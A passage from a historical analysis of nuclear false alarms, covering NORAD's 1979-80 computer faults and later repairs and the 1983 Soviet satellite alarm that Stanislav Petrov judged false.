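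There was good evidence that the multiplexer was at fault. Budura notes that NORAD was using the same computer configuration each time, and a multiplexer fault would corrupt the outgoing messages while leaving NORAD's own screens clean, which is what happened. Tracing the fault to one chip was harder. Investigators found silver tarnish on the pins of the suspected chip, a type 74175, and wondered whether it had caused the intermittent failure. Texas Instruments, a private laboratory in Boulder and the Air Force Academy's chemists each investigated the tarnish and ruled it out. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, also ruled it out but still concluded that the chip was responsible, leaving the cause of its failure unknown.

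On 12 July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement. The National Security Archive notes that Brown's statement seems to conflict with the Senate report, according to which NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June. The Archive suggests that only later attempts failed.

A chip that passes its tests may still have caused the alarms, because intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. This one had appeared for six seconds on 28 May and then not for several days. The absence of further alarms was weak evidence that the chip was at fault, because NORAD had stopped using the multiplexers on 6 June. That would also have stopped any alarms caused by a bad connection elsewhere in the same unit. Air Force auditors who checked more than 400 circuits in the 427M system found wiring errors, but nobody linked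 these to the alarms.

Brown's reports to Carter were less reassuring than the one he had written in November, and he did not repeat his claim that the possibility of a recurrence had been eliminated. The earlier alarm had come from a test, and he could promise to control tests. This time the equipment had failed in ordinary use, which further weakened his confidence in the computers. He wrote, "I consider the situation to be very serious." In July he warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

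### The call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about the American alarms comes from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir, and Gates heard it from Brzezinski. At three in the morning Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke him to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time and told him that the other warning systems showed no launches. According to Gates, someone had put exercise tapes into the computer by mistake.

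The tapes suggest that the call came in November 1979. The National Security Archive gave that date in 2012, and so did Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). But an almost identical article by Kimball (2019), published the following month for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, which looks like a correction. A *New Yorker* article quoted by Boing Boing (2016) also gives the June date.

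June is the better fit, mainly because of the time. The November alarm began at 10:50 a.m. in Washington, when nobody would have needed to wake Brzezinski, while the first June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. SAC's crews were certainly starting their engines that night. The numbers also fit reasonably well. The *New Yorker* gives 220 missiles and then 2,200, and the failing chip could have produced both. The declassified chronologies contain no display of 2,200, but the 200 submarine missiles and 2,020 ICBMs add up to 2,220, and someone relaying the total by telephone might well have rounded it.

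Odom also listened to the conference on 3 June. "I monitored the call last night – eerie," he wrote in a note that the National Security Archive published in 2020.

Odom's notes also show how Brzezinski or Gates could have mixed up the alarms, because Odom had been called about an earlier one. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the NMCC had put him on a threat assessment conference at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast was reporting, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and Brown, but he held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the experience "chilling" and had wondered how to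 use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

That alarm cannot be the one in Gates's story, because it involved a single missile and nobody telephoned Brzezinski. But within eight months he had received Odom's account of a frightening night call, news of a simulated attack in November and reports of thousands of missiles in June. Someone retelling the June alarm years later could easily have confused its cause with that of the November alarm.

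The June date also has problems. The threat assessment conference, presumably the call that Odom monitored, began more than twenty minutes into the alarm and lasted about eight minutes. That was just long enough for three telephone calls, but NORAD had already assessed the data as false by then. It is odd that Odom would have reported an all-out attack from a conference whose members did not believe one was happening. Perhaps someone had alerted him earlier, or he heard the numbers before learning that the members doubted them.

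Brzezinski's memorandum to Carter about the June alarm does not mention a night call. Neither does the declassified text of *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum Odom wrote a few days after the second alarm. Odom was arguing for an outside commission, and for forces that could survive an attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A story about Brzezinski, his boss, nearly recommending retaliation would have helped his case. However, parts of Odom's memorandum are still secret, and Brzezinski would hardly have needed reminding of such a call.

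So the call probably took place on 3 June, but the only evidence for what the two men said is a second-hand account published sixteen years later. If that account is right, Brzezinski was about to advise Carter to retaliate against an attack that the officers at all four command posts had already dismissed.

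## What the United States repaired after 1980, and what it did not

After the June 1980 alarms, engineers faced two weaknesses that needed separate repairs. Test data could get into the live system, as it had in November 1979, and a failing chip could corrupt the system's outgoing messages, as it had that June.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software inside the live installation | A separate test facility in Colorado Springs |
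| Line-check messages had the format of an attack warning | Line checks that report only the state of the line |
| NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm when one reports missiles |
| Too few checks compared outgoing messages with the data behind them | Error-detecting codes, and programs that trace each message |
| SAC's controller alerted the crews on any indication of attack | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data |

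### A separate place for tests

The test facility was a working equivalent of 427M with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. GAO put its cost at $16 million. It began limited operation on 29 September 1980, allowing programmers to test new software to its limits without disrupting live warnings. Nobody would pay for such a facility before the November alarm. Hart and Goldwater reported that after the alarm, officials gave the necessary approvals in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

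Separate buildings protect the live system even when somebody forgets Brown's rule against connecting the test computer without notice. But they would not have prevented the two mistakes of March 1980, when test data came from a radar in California and an operator in Australia.

### Checking the outgoing messages

The new line-check messages had no space for a number of missiles, so a stray 2 could no longer produce a false report of an attack. If NORAD's equipment sent a message reporting missiles, a monitor on the line set off an alarm in the command post. The staff could now also see what the other posts were receiving.

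GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. This put a person between a faulty computer and SAC but added some delay. The delay mattered less because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars still sent their data directly to SAC.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a kind of error-detecting code that engineers had known since the early 1960s. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the first switching computers for the Arpanet, helped design and verify it. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a pattern agreed in advance, and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division. If the two remainders differ, the data changed in transit.

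In a small example, the message is one digit, written in four bits, and the pattern is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to make room for a three-bit code, then divides by the pattern without borrowing. The remainder is the code. The digit 0 becomes 0000000, which leaves a remainder of 000. The digit 2 is 0010 in binary, so it becomes 0010000, or 10000 without the leading zeros. The sender writes the pattern under the first four bits and puts down a 0 where the two bits agree and a 1 where they differ, so 1000 over 1011 gives 0011. Bringing down the last 0 gives 00110, or 110. That is shorter than the pattern, so the division stops, and 110 is the code for 2.

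Suppose NORAD sends a 0 with its code, 0000 000, and a fault later in transmission changes this to 0010 000. The receiver reads a 2, calculates that the code should be 110, and rejects the message because the code it received is 000. If the fault instead occurs before the equipment calculates the code, the equipment calculates the correct code for the wrong digit and sends 0010 110. The codes then match, so the receiver accepts a false report of two missiles even though every step of the check has worked.

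The second case was a real danger at NORAD, because the faulty part was the multiplexer that assembled the messages. A code calculated there after the chip had turned a 0 into a 2 would not have caught the error. The designers probably saw this, since Hart and Goldwater describe the check as end-to-end, and NORAD's new tracing programs compared the data entering the message equipment with the message that came out.

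Even a perfect check of this kind would not have stopped the November 1979 alarm, because the simulated missiles were in the data before NORAD's equipment formed any messages. The codes would have confirmed that the other posts were receiving the false attack messages exactly as NORAD's computers had produced them.

### The new instruction at SAC

SAC's change needed no new equipment. Instead of alerting the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack, "under most conditions" the duty officer would now compare NORAD's data with the data the sensors sent him directly. On 3 and 6 June the comparison would have shown missiles on one display and none on the other, and the crews could have stayed in their barracks. Hart and Goldwater called the change interim, but the comparison also takes some of the time the bombers have to escape.

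Other commands received a similar rule on 12 June, which barred them from moving forces or raising their readiness in response to a displayed threat unless direct sensor data confirmed it. A memorandum to Brown two days later describes a conference call to make sure every command understood the new procedures. NORAD's commander also had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond precautionary measures, according to a Pentagon fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection.

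### The two inquiries

Hart and Goldwater found two larger problems. Four Air Force commands shared the warning system: one ran the sensors, another the communications, and a third the post in Cheyenne Mountain, while a fourth developed new equipment. Purchases of missile-warning computers also had to follow the same rules as purchases of payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years, and in most cases the equipment was obsolete before it went into use. The senators wanted to put one commander in charge of all the equipment and exempt missile warning from the normal purchasing rules.

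The Senate report did not claim that either problem had caused the June alarms, and it said no evidence had been found that management had. But Representative Jack Brooks, whose committee oversaw the government's computer purchases, took the report to mean that the buying process was a primary cause, and he asked GAO to investigate. Brooks had a stake in the answer because the purchasing rules were based on a 1965 law known as the Brooks Act.

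GAO found no link between the law and either the alarms or the delays to 427M. Its best evidence came from comparing 427M with a typical upgrade, which NORAD estimated took 34 months to choose and order the equipment and 30 months to install, program and test it. The first stage of 427M also took 34 months, but the second was on course to take 121.

The auditors traced that delay to management and to the computers. In 1975 the programme had eight contractors and four contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the people running the programme to move to Colorado. The computers were the standard model of the military's worldwide command system, which the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use in 1970. They were not built to process data as it arrived. Making their software do so cost nearly $3 million a year, about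 a quarter of NORAD's software spending. The computers also lacked capacity, so NORAD postponed 49 of its missile-warning requirements.

The timetable weakens the senators' case less than it seems to. Buying 427M took no longer than usual, but the senators had complained that the usual time was too long, and NORAD's 64 months falls within their five to seven years. 427M is also a weak test of the ordinary rules, because the 1970 order replaced a normal purchase. GAO's case against the management is stronger. GAO had made the same diagnosis in 1978, before there were any alarms to explain or a request from Brooks, and the senators independently disliked the division of responsibility.

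GAO attributed the alarms to faulty test procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, but bad management may still have contributed to the first one. The Air Force accepted 427M in September 1979 without having acted effectively on the auditors' warnings, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of testimony to Congress. Two months later, programmers were still testing the unfinished system inside the mountain.

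### The replacement programme

NORAD planned to replace all of its 427M computer system by 1988. In 1981 GAO thought the planning was logical and saw no great need to hurry, since the test facility and an interim upgrade of the communications computers would keep the old system going. It therefore advised against the senators' proposal to let NORAD buy computers through a faster process.

Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), also testimony to Congress, was less encouraging. It projected that modern equipment would arrive in 1992 at the earliest. It acknowledged that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier alarms, but reported that "false events" had not stopped. The term is loose and could cover anything from a garbled message to a screen full of missiles. Bruce Blair, writing in the early 1990s, also held that the warning system kept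 failing after 1980, but without triggering alert measures. If he was right, the repairs did more to contain false data than to prevent it.

GAO also found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically, which complicated SAC's new instruction. A duty officer who sees 2,000 missiles on one display and none on the other can be fairly sure that something is broken. But if he sees three on one and two on the other, the computers may only be handling the same signals differently, so he learns much less from the comparison.

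By 1989 the Air Force had been working on five separate modernisation programmes for almost eight years, but no phase of any of them was operational, according to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989). It planned to have spent more than $775 million by the end of that fiscal year and needed at least another $535 million and five more years. The parts still used different communications standards and even different attack scenarios. GAO criticised managers for putting such problems off instead of solving them.

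GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) reports that in April 1989 the Air Force declared the first part of a new space-tracking centre operational, after moving many of its required functions into the next part. This does not quite fit the 1989 auditors' finding. They may not have counted that part as operational, or their information may have been a few months old.

The Air Force had by then combined the programmes and told Congress they would cost about $1.6 billion. GAO put the cost at more than $1.9 billion, because the Air Force's figure left out testing, maintenance and several known requirements. Engineers had modelled the new communications system under nine attack scenarios, and it could not handle the message flow in any of them until they added rules for which messages to process first. On another system, the Air Force had accepted a delay of about 15 seconds in switching between critical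 displays, although the specification allowed only two. Unlike the faults of 1980, these would have mattered most in a real attack, when a slow system can delay a true warning.

In 1981 the system was expected to be finished in seven years. In 1985 modern equipment was again expected in seven years, and in 1989 and 1991 completion was still forecast to be about five years away. Hart and Goldwater had warned that an eight-year upgrade might take more than twice as long under the existing rules, and they were nearly right. But GAO repeatedly traced the delays to causes closer to those it had identified in 1978 than to the rules. In July 1990 the Air Force's Inspector General reported that no single organisation was responsible for making the parts work together.

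### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* asks whether organisations that handle nuclear weapons learn from their mistakes. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time, and events follow one another so quickly that there is little chance to intervene. Perrow was also wary of extra safety devices, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

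High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are dangerous but have few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backups for important parts, thorough training, and a habit of learning from small errors.

Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the system as a whole had worked because its "human part" had judged the false information correctly. They also expected more false alerts and offered no guarantee about them. Brown went further in a memorandum to Carter in June 1980, suggesting that officials tell the public they were confident that human safeguards would "catch all" false alerts, whatever their origin. A handful of successes cannot support that claim. Officers would have to judge about 300 similarly difficult false alarms without a mistake before one could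 be 95 per cent confident that they would be fooled by fewer than one in 100.

Sagan sided with Perrow. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design, and thought that officials who blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape were avoiding the organisation's own failings. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that he did not have the records the government has since declassified. However, several of the NORAD papers in the Archive's collection came from Sagan.

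The absence of a nuclear war fits high-reliability theory and the string of false alarms fits Perrow's theory, so neither fact helps much to decide between them. NORAD's response in the months between the two American alarms is a better test. If NORAD was the kind of organisation the Berkeley researchers described, it should have responded to the November alarm by searching for every way false data could reach the command posts. Officials would have dealt with the one fault they knew of and looked no further if Sagan was right.

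Brown's assurance to Carter that "such an incident" could not recur looks like the behaviour Sagan described. Read strictly, it covered only test data entering the live system from the test computer, so a failing chip does not contradict it. But such a narrow assurance was of little use to Carter, who needed to know whether the command posts might receive another false warning of attack for any reason.

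Some learning took place. No fighters took off in June, the president's command post stayed on the ground, and NORAD was getting its test facility. But the review board had spent four months on one piece of recording equipment, while nobody dealt with the outgoing messages at the other end of the system. The broad search began only after June. Honeywell checked its equipment in 427M, other contractors examined the power supplies and software, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied operators' displays and procedures. Little of this work concerned the chip, and most of it could have begun in November.

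The problem is easier to see in hindsight, and an auditor in the winter of 1979 might well have looked at a line check full of zeros and moved on. But NORAD had made trouble harder to notice by keeping no records, before June 1980, of the false data that its computers and lines produced.

Even after June, Odom did not trust the military to look widely enough. He called for an outside commission in a memorandum that the State Department has since published. In it he wrote that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone", and that an in-house review by Brown would be inadequate. Brown's task force did include outside computer experts, but it examined NORAD's computer system, while Odom also had doubts about the plans for launching missiles on that system's warnings.

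So the test favours Sagan on how the organisation learned, but gives less support to Perrow's stronger claim that such accidents are unavoidable. The November alarm is a fair example of what Perrow had in mind, since nobody could reconstruct the route the data took. But in June a part failed, a poor design let the error through, and a well-known kind of check could have caught it. GAO called both types of failure preventable.

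The false alarms also only partly support Perrow's suspicion of safety devices. The November alarm began with a test of better warning software, and the June alarms began with a message meant to prove that the line worked. But another safety device, the direct feed from the sensors, exposed all of them as false. Officers at SAC had used it to recognize within a minute that the simulated attack was not real. A standing instruction to compare warnings with the direct feed would have cost almost nothing, but SAC issued one only after its controllers had twice sent the crews out to their bombers.

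## Why a Soviet satellite reported missiles in September 1983

Each American alarm looked false once officers compared their displays with the sensors. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the error began with a sensor. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched an ICBM, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control station, doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. The Cato Institute, summarising a 2001 paper by the physicist Geoffrey Forden, counts four false alerts over some twenty years and blames satellites for only this one. In the other three, satellites helped to show that there was no attack.

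### Watching the missile fields from the side

Oko's satellites flew in Molniya orbits, long ellipses named after the Soviet communications satellites that also used them. Podvig gives the lowest point as about 600 km above the Earth and the highest as about 39,700 km. Each satellite slowed as it climbed, from about 10 km a second at the lowest point to about 1.5 km a second at the highest, so it spent most of each circuit high above the northern hemisphere. A circuit took 718 minutes, almost exactly half a day, so the satellite passed over the same places every day.

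The satellite, high in its orbit, viewed the American missile fields from the side across the Arctic, so that a rising missile would soon appear against black space. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile when its motors burned out. If the satellite was higher, the missile's plume appeared against the Earth's surface, where the sensors could not detect it.

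Each satellite could therefore watch the fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. American satellites looked straight down, which required better sensors but fewer satellites. Podvig adds two practical reasons for the Soviet choice. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, and one looking down on the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet territory. Early Soviet satellites also wore out too quickly to justify the more expensive launch to geostationary orbit.

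The sideways view also helped to suppress sunlight, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Infrared light leaving the ground at 10 degrees above the horizon crosses between five and six times as much air as light going straight up, and the air absorbs much of it. Sunlit ground and low cloud should therefore have looked dim.

The designers knew that sunlight, either direct or reflected off clouds, could still blind a satellite. They planned for up to nine satellites, partly so that several could watch the same area at once and would not all be blinded together. This overlap was meant to keep the system from missing a launch, which is a different problem from mistaking a reflection for one.

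### The system in 1983

Only seven of Oko's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

The system had seven working satellites when it went on full duty. It probably also had seven on the night of the alarm, judging by Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes. Two attempts to add satellites in 1983 had failed: one launched in April blew itself up in August, and another launched in July never reached its working orbit. Forden and colleagues say there were nine on the night of the alarm, but by Podvig's later count the system first had nine in June 1987. Cosmos 1382, the satellite they say caused the alarm, was 15 months old.

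Accounts differ on how much anyone relied on Oko at this stage. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, maintained in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop, but Oko had formally begun combat duty in 1982. The Soviet practice of formally accepting systems long before they were finished may partly explain the conflict. The military had already accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working.

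The satellite warning system had to filter out many signals that did not come from missiles. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and warning troops, recalled that the satellites observed thousands of aircraft taking off on afterburner every day, as well as the bright lights of American cities at night. His recollections appear in Поздеев (2019), in the Russian memorial volume *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"). Engineers ran experiments on the most difficult situations and corrected the programs afterwards. By Votintsev's account, the system reached its required performance only in the mid-1980s.

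### How clouds could look like missiles

Forden and colleagues published the best-known reconstruction of the error, and they call it a guess. It runs as follows.

Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit over northern Europe, where it was night. The missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in daylight, at the edge of the Earth as viewed from the satellite. Scattered clouds lay high above the fields, over most of the air that would normally have absorbed the infrared light they reflected. Two days after the autumn equinox, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. As the alignment shifted, one cloud after another lit up, and the computer counted each as a launch.

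The argument depends on the difference between diffuse and mirror-like reflection. Clouds normally reflect sunlight diffusely, scattering it in every direction, so only a tiny share reaches any one observer. A mirror reflects light in one direction, at the same angle at which it arrived.

A perfect mirror reflects sunlight in a beam about half a degree wide, and anyone in the beam sees a patch as bright as the Sun's surface. With the Sun overhead, that patch is about 46,000 times as bright as a perfectly white, diffuse surface. No cloud is a perfect mirror, but if a thousandth of its surface acted as one and faced the right way, the cloud would still look nearly fifty times as bright as usual. A detection threshold set for ordinary clouds could easily be too low to exclude such a reflection.

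The article is careless about some details, such as the highest point of the orbit, which it puts at almost 32,000 km. A satellite that climbed no higher would circle the Earth in about nine and a half hours and would not return to the same place each day. Podvig's figure of 39,700 km fits the half-day orbit. More seriously, Forden and colleagues had not established that there were high clouds over Malmstrom. They wrote "if there were indeed high clouds", and a weather record for that afternoon could have supported the idea or ruled it out.

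### The Sun over Montana

The reconstruction also has a problem with the time of day. In September 1983 the Soviet Union and Montana were both on summer time, and Moscow was ten hours ahead. A quarter past midnight in Moscow on 26 September was therefore a quarter past two in the afternoon of 25 September at Malmstrom. The standard formula for the Sun's height gives these figures:

| Moscow, 26 September | Malmstrom, 25 September | Sun's height above the horizon at Malmstrom |
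|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | 14:15 | 40° |
| 02:15 | 16:15 | 28° |
| 04:15 | 18:15 | 10° |
| 05:15 | 19:15 | 0° (sunset) |

A level mirror reflects sunlight to a satellite only if the Sun and the satellite are at the same angle above the horizon, on opposite sides of the sky. At the time of the alarm, the compass directions were about right. The Sun was south-south-west of Malmstrom, and a satellite over northern Europe would have been roughly north-north-east. But the Sun was 40 degrees above the horizon, while the satellite had to be below about 12 degrees to detect missiles. Level clouds would have reflected the sunlight nearly 30 degrees above the satellite.

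Forden and colleagues also write that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have met the Sun at the moment of the alarm. But the Sun would have had to be almost on the horizon, which happened about five hours later. Confusion over Soviet summer time cannot explain the difference, because one hour later the Sun would still have been about 35 degrees above the horizon.

So the published explanation, that cloud reflected sunlight like a mirror, does not fit the published time of the alarm. Sunlight could still have caused it. Clouds are rarely flat, and reflecting surfaces tilted by about 15 degrees would have sent the beam to the satellite. The equinox would then matter much less, since tilted surfaces could produce a glint on many other dates. Ordinary diffuse light from high cloud might also have triggered the alarm, if the program was bad enough at recognising it.

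### What the Soviet witnesses remembered

Votintsev says that the "terminator", the line between day and night, set off the alarm, and that the program was not ready for periods of increased solar activity. He does not mention clouds. He describes the false report as a mass launch, although the system reported only five missiles, and dates it to July 1983 rather than September.

The month matters because an alignment specific to the equinox could not have occurred in July. Podvig returned to the question in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), a post on his blog, Russian strategic nuclear forces. He notes that a semi-official Russian history also gives July, but thinks this may be a mistake. The history could have taken the date from Votintsev, whose recollections first appeared in 1993, in which case it is not independent evidence for July.

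A colonel who represented the military customer gives a fuller explanation in the volume that Pozdeev compiled. He describes an inquiry into a false satellite report, which may well be the September 1983 one, but his account and Votintsev's differ on who was in charge. Votintsev says a deputy chief of the General Staff was chairman, with Votintsev and the system's chief designer, Anatoly Savin, as deputies. The colonel says Votintsev chaired the commission and Savin was on leave. They could be describing two stages of one investigation, or two different alarms.

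The colonel's commission argued for three days and nights. Votintsev's side wanted to blame the equipment and its programs, while the designers wanted to blame the crews. They could not examine the satellite and had little telemetry, so they had to infer the cause. They concluded that the false report came when the sensors were briefly dazzled as the observed area passed between light and shadow. If this was the 1983 alarm, the official Soviet explanation was also an inference, though the commission had better access to the data than outsiders did.

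This explanation also fits poorly with the time of day, since it was early afternoon at Malmstrom, five hours before sunset. However, the line between day and night crossed the Arctic between the satellite and the missile fields, and a wide enough view would have included it. Votintsev elsewhere uses "terminator" for a satellite's passage into the Earth's shadow, but that meaning does not fit here because a satellite so high above northern Europe at midnight would have been well clear of the shadow.

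The accounts agree that sunlight reached the sensors in a way the program could not handle, and this is reasonably certain. In his 2002 history, Podvig also blames software that failed to handle reflections of the Sun properly, though he refers readers to Forden for the analysis. The mirror-like clouds are a conjecture by outside analysts, and no Soviet witness quoted here reports seeing them.

### The computer's confidence

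Popular accounts often say that the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, but neither Podvig nor Forden and colleagues mention such a rating. The Soviet system did distinguish between stronger and weaker detections. Vladimir Strelnikov, the first commander of the Soviet early-warning army, recalled that the higher command posts received the signal "Attention" when a missile was detected with insufficient reliability. At the radar stations, the same word meant that the display had run out of room for targets. The designers later removed this confusion.

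If the computer did rate the September alarm highly, the rating probably measured how closely the bright spots resembled missile plumes, and a strong reflection could score well. The rating would not have accounted for how often sunlight produced the same pattern unless someone had already collected such cases and built them into the program.

Podvig writes that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command. Nobody at the satellite station had to approve the result first. Oko's designers were particularly proud that computers, rather than people, made the assessment.

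### New software and a second angle

The colonel's commission proposed gathering statistics on passages between light and shadow to "teach" the programs to allow for the effect. Forden and colleagues report that later changes to the hardware and software filtered out rare reflections.

Such a filter is practical because the Sun's position is predictable. A program can calculate when and where a reflection is likely and require more evidence before it reports a launch from there. However, it will be slower to report a real launch from the same place at the same time, or may miss it. The filter also covers only effects that engineers have already recorded. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, the Russians had more than 15 years of observations, but in 1983 they had very few from a full working system.

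The second remedy was to watch from a different angle. In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into geostationary orbit, and by May it was over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west, where it could watch the missile fields around the clock. Forden and colleagues see this as consistent with their reconstruction, but it is weak evidence because the plan predated the alarm. The Soviet Union had tried a warning satellite in geostationary orbit in 1975 and had registered this position in 1981, with a planned start in 1982. The alarm may still have sped up the project.

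The geostationary satellite's new position was well suited to catching an error like the one in September. From Malmstrom, the satellite was almost due east and slightly below the horizon, so clouds there were out of its view and a missile would have come into view only after climbing about 45 km. If a satellite in a Molniya orbit reported launches from Montana and the geostationary one detected nothing rising, the crew had strong reason to doubt the report.

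Missile fields further east, such as those in Missouri, were inside the geostationary satellite's horizon, so clouds over them could still reflect light towards it. Forden and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that at least one of the two views would certainly be free of reflections. Podvig notes that reflections and direct sunlight could blind this satellite as well. It was the same first-generation model as the others, with the same sensors, and its position was empty for a year from December 1986. In 1979 the military had ordered satellites that could look straight down, but the first did not fly until 1991, and Russia began launching a newer type in 2015, according to the *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces.

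Two satellites of the same type provide only one kind of evidence, so a check based on different physics had to come from radar. The Sun could also interfere with radars. An unsigned list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, records that solar noise caused warnings of heavy interference at Soviet stations in April 1980 and December 1982. On the night of the alarm, the Sun was below the horizon at the radars in the European part of the country, so it could not interfere with them. But warheads would rise into those radars' view at most 15 minutes before impact.

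## How Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false

Petrov could not wait for the radars, because any delay left the Soviet leaders less time to decide. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had decided in under five minutes, according to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), Peace Magazine's reprint of an article by Forden, Podvig and Postol.

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and an engineer by training. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) describes him as deputy head of the department that maintained the warning system's software. He worked regular 12-hour shifts as duty officer to stay familiar with how the system behaved. Most of what is known about his thinking that night comes from interviews he gave long afterwards.

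### The night at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the report's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and for a few seconds he sat and stared at the panel. According to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, 120 technicians and officers were in the hall below him. They jumped up and looked towards his post, and he told them over the intercom to sit down and get on with their work.

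The crew began checking the satellite and the computer for faults, but a full check took about ten minutes. Other operators were watching images from the satellite's telescopes and saw no missile. Within minutes the system had reported four more launches, and the panel had changed from "launch" to a warning of a missile attack. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

It is unclear how many launches the system had reported by the time Petrov called. In the BBC interview, he called after all five. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says he suspected an error from the start and kept to that view through the next four reports. In one account, he had already declared the alarm false after the first launch and was still on the telephone when the second appeared. If so, "only five missiles" cannot have been his original reason, though a single missile would have looked even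 less like the start of a war.

Petrov then had to wait, for 15 minutes according to the Sun Journal or 23 according to BBC News. Radar could have begun to show whether the attack was real after about 15 minutes, while 23 minutes is closer to when the missiles would have landed.

### What he told his superiors

Petrov did not report an attack, but by his own account he did report the alarm. Many popular accounts say he kept the alarm to himself, probably because the writers confused the two. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short item from an American security institute, says he decided not to report it to his superiors, as do Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, and the BBC's obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*. The BBC's 2013 article opens with him not reporting the missiles but later has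 him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction.

Petrov's commanders disagree about whether the false report left the station. In the memorial volume compiled by Pozdeev, General Votintsev credits Petrov with stopping it before it reached the early-warning command post. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, says in the same book that the report went out and that Petrov then told the command post it was false. Sobinov was closer to the events, although he too reached the station only after Petrov's call. His version also fits better with the fact that the computer forwarded its alarms automatically.

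It is harder to establish whether the alarm went higher. Russia Matters reports that it went automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues treat this only as a possibility, which they infer from Petrov's memory of people calling him for more information. Those callers could just as well have been at the early-warning command post. Yevgeny Gavrilin, the colonel whose inquiry may have concerned this alarm, recalled with relief that the false report had not gone beyond the warning system to the country's main command posts.

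### Did he break his orders?

BBC News calls Petrov's decision a breach of his instructions and a dereliction of duty. Petrov himself described a narrower rule, under which the duty officer had to base his decision on the computer's readouts but had no limit on how long he could think before reporting. By that account, he should have confirmed the attack. The Sun Journal reports that he wrote the emergency protocol himself, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

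Sobinov, however, told Votintsev that night that Petrov and his crew had acted correctly, "according to the Instruction". He had an interest in saying so, because a breach would have reflected badly on his own command. But Forden and colleagues also describe the station's job as validating the satellites' warnings, which would serve little purpose if the officer could only confirm them.

Without the text of the instruction, it is uncertain whether Petrov followed it. He seems to have done his duty to report, but he may have broken the rule about which evidence counted. His superiors did not reprimand him for his report or for his choice of evidence.

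### How good were his reasons?

Evidence supports a false alarm only if it is more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. Suppose the operators watching the telescope images would have missed a real attack three times in ten and would never have seen a missile that was not there. The fact that they saw nothing would then favour a false alarm by 10 to 3. If they would have missed a real attack nine times in ten, it would favour a false alarm by only 10 to 9, which is very weak evidence.

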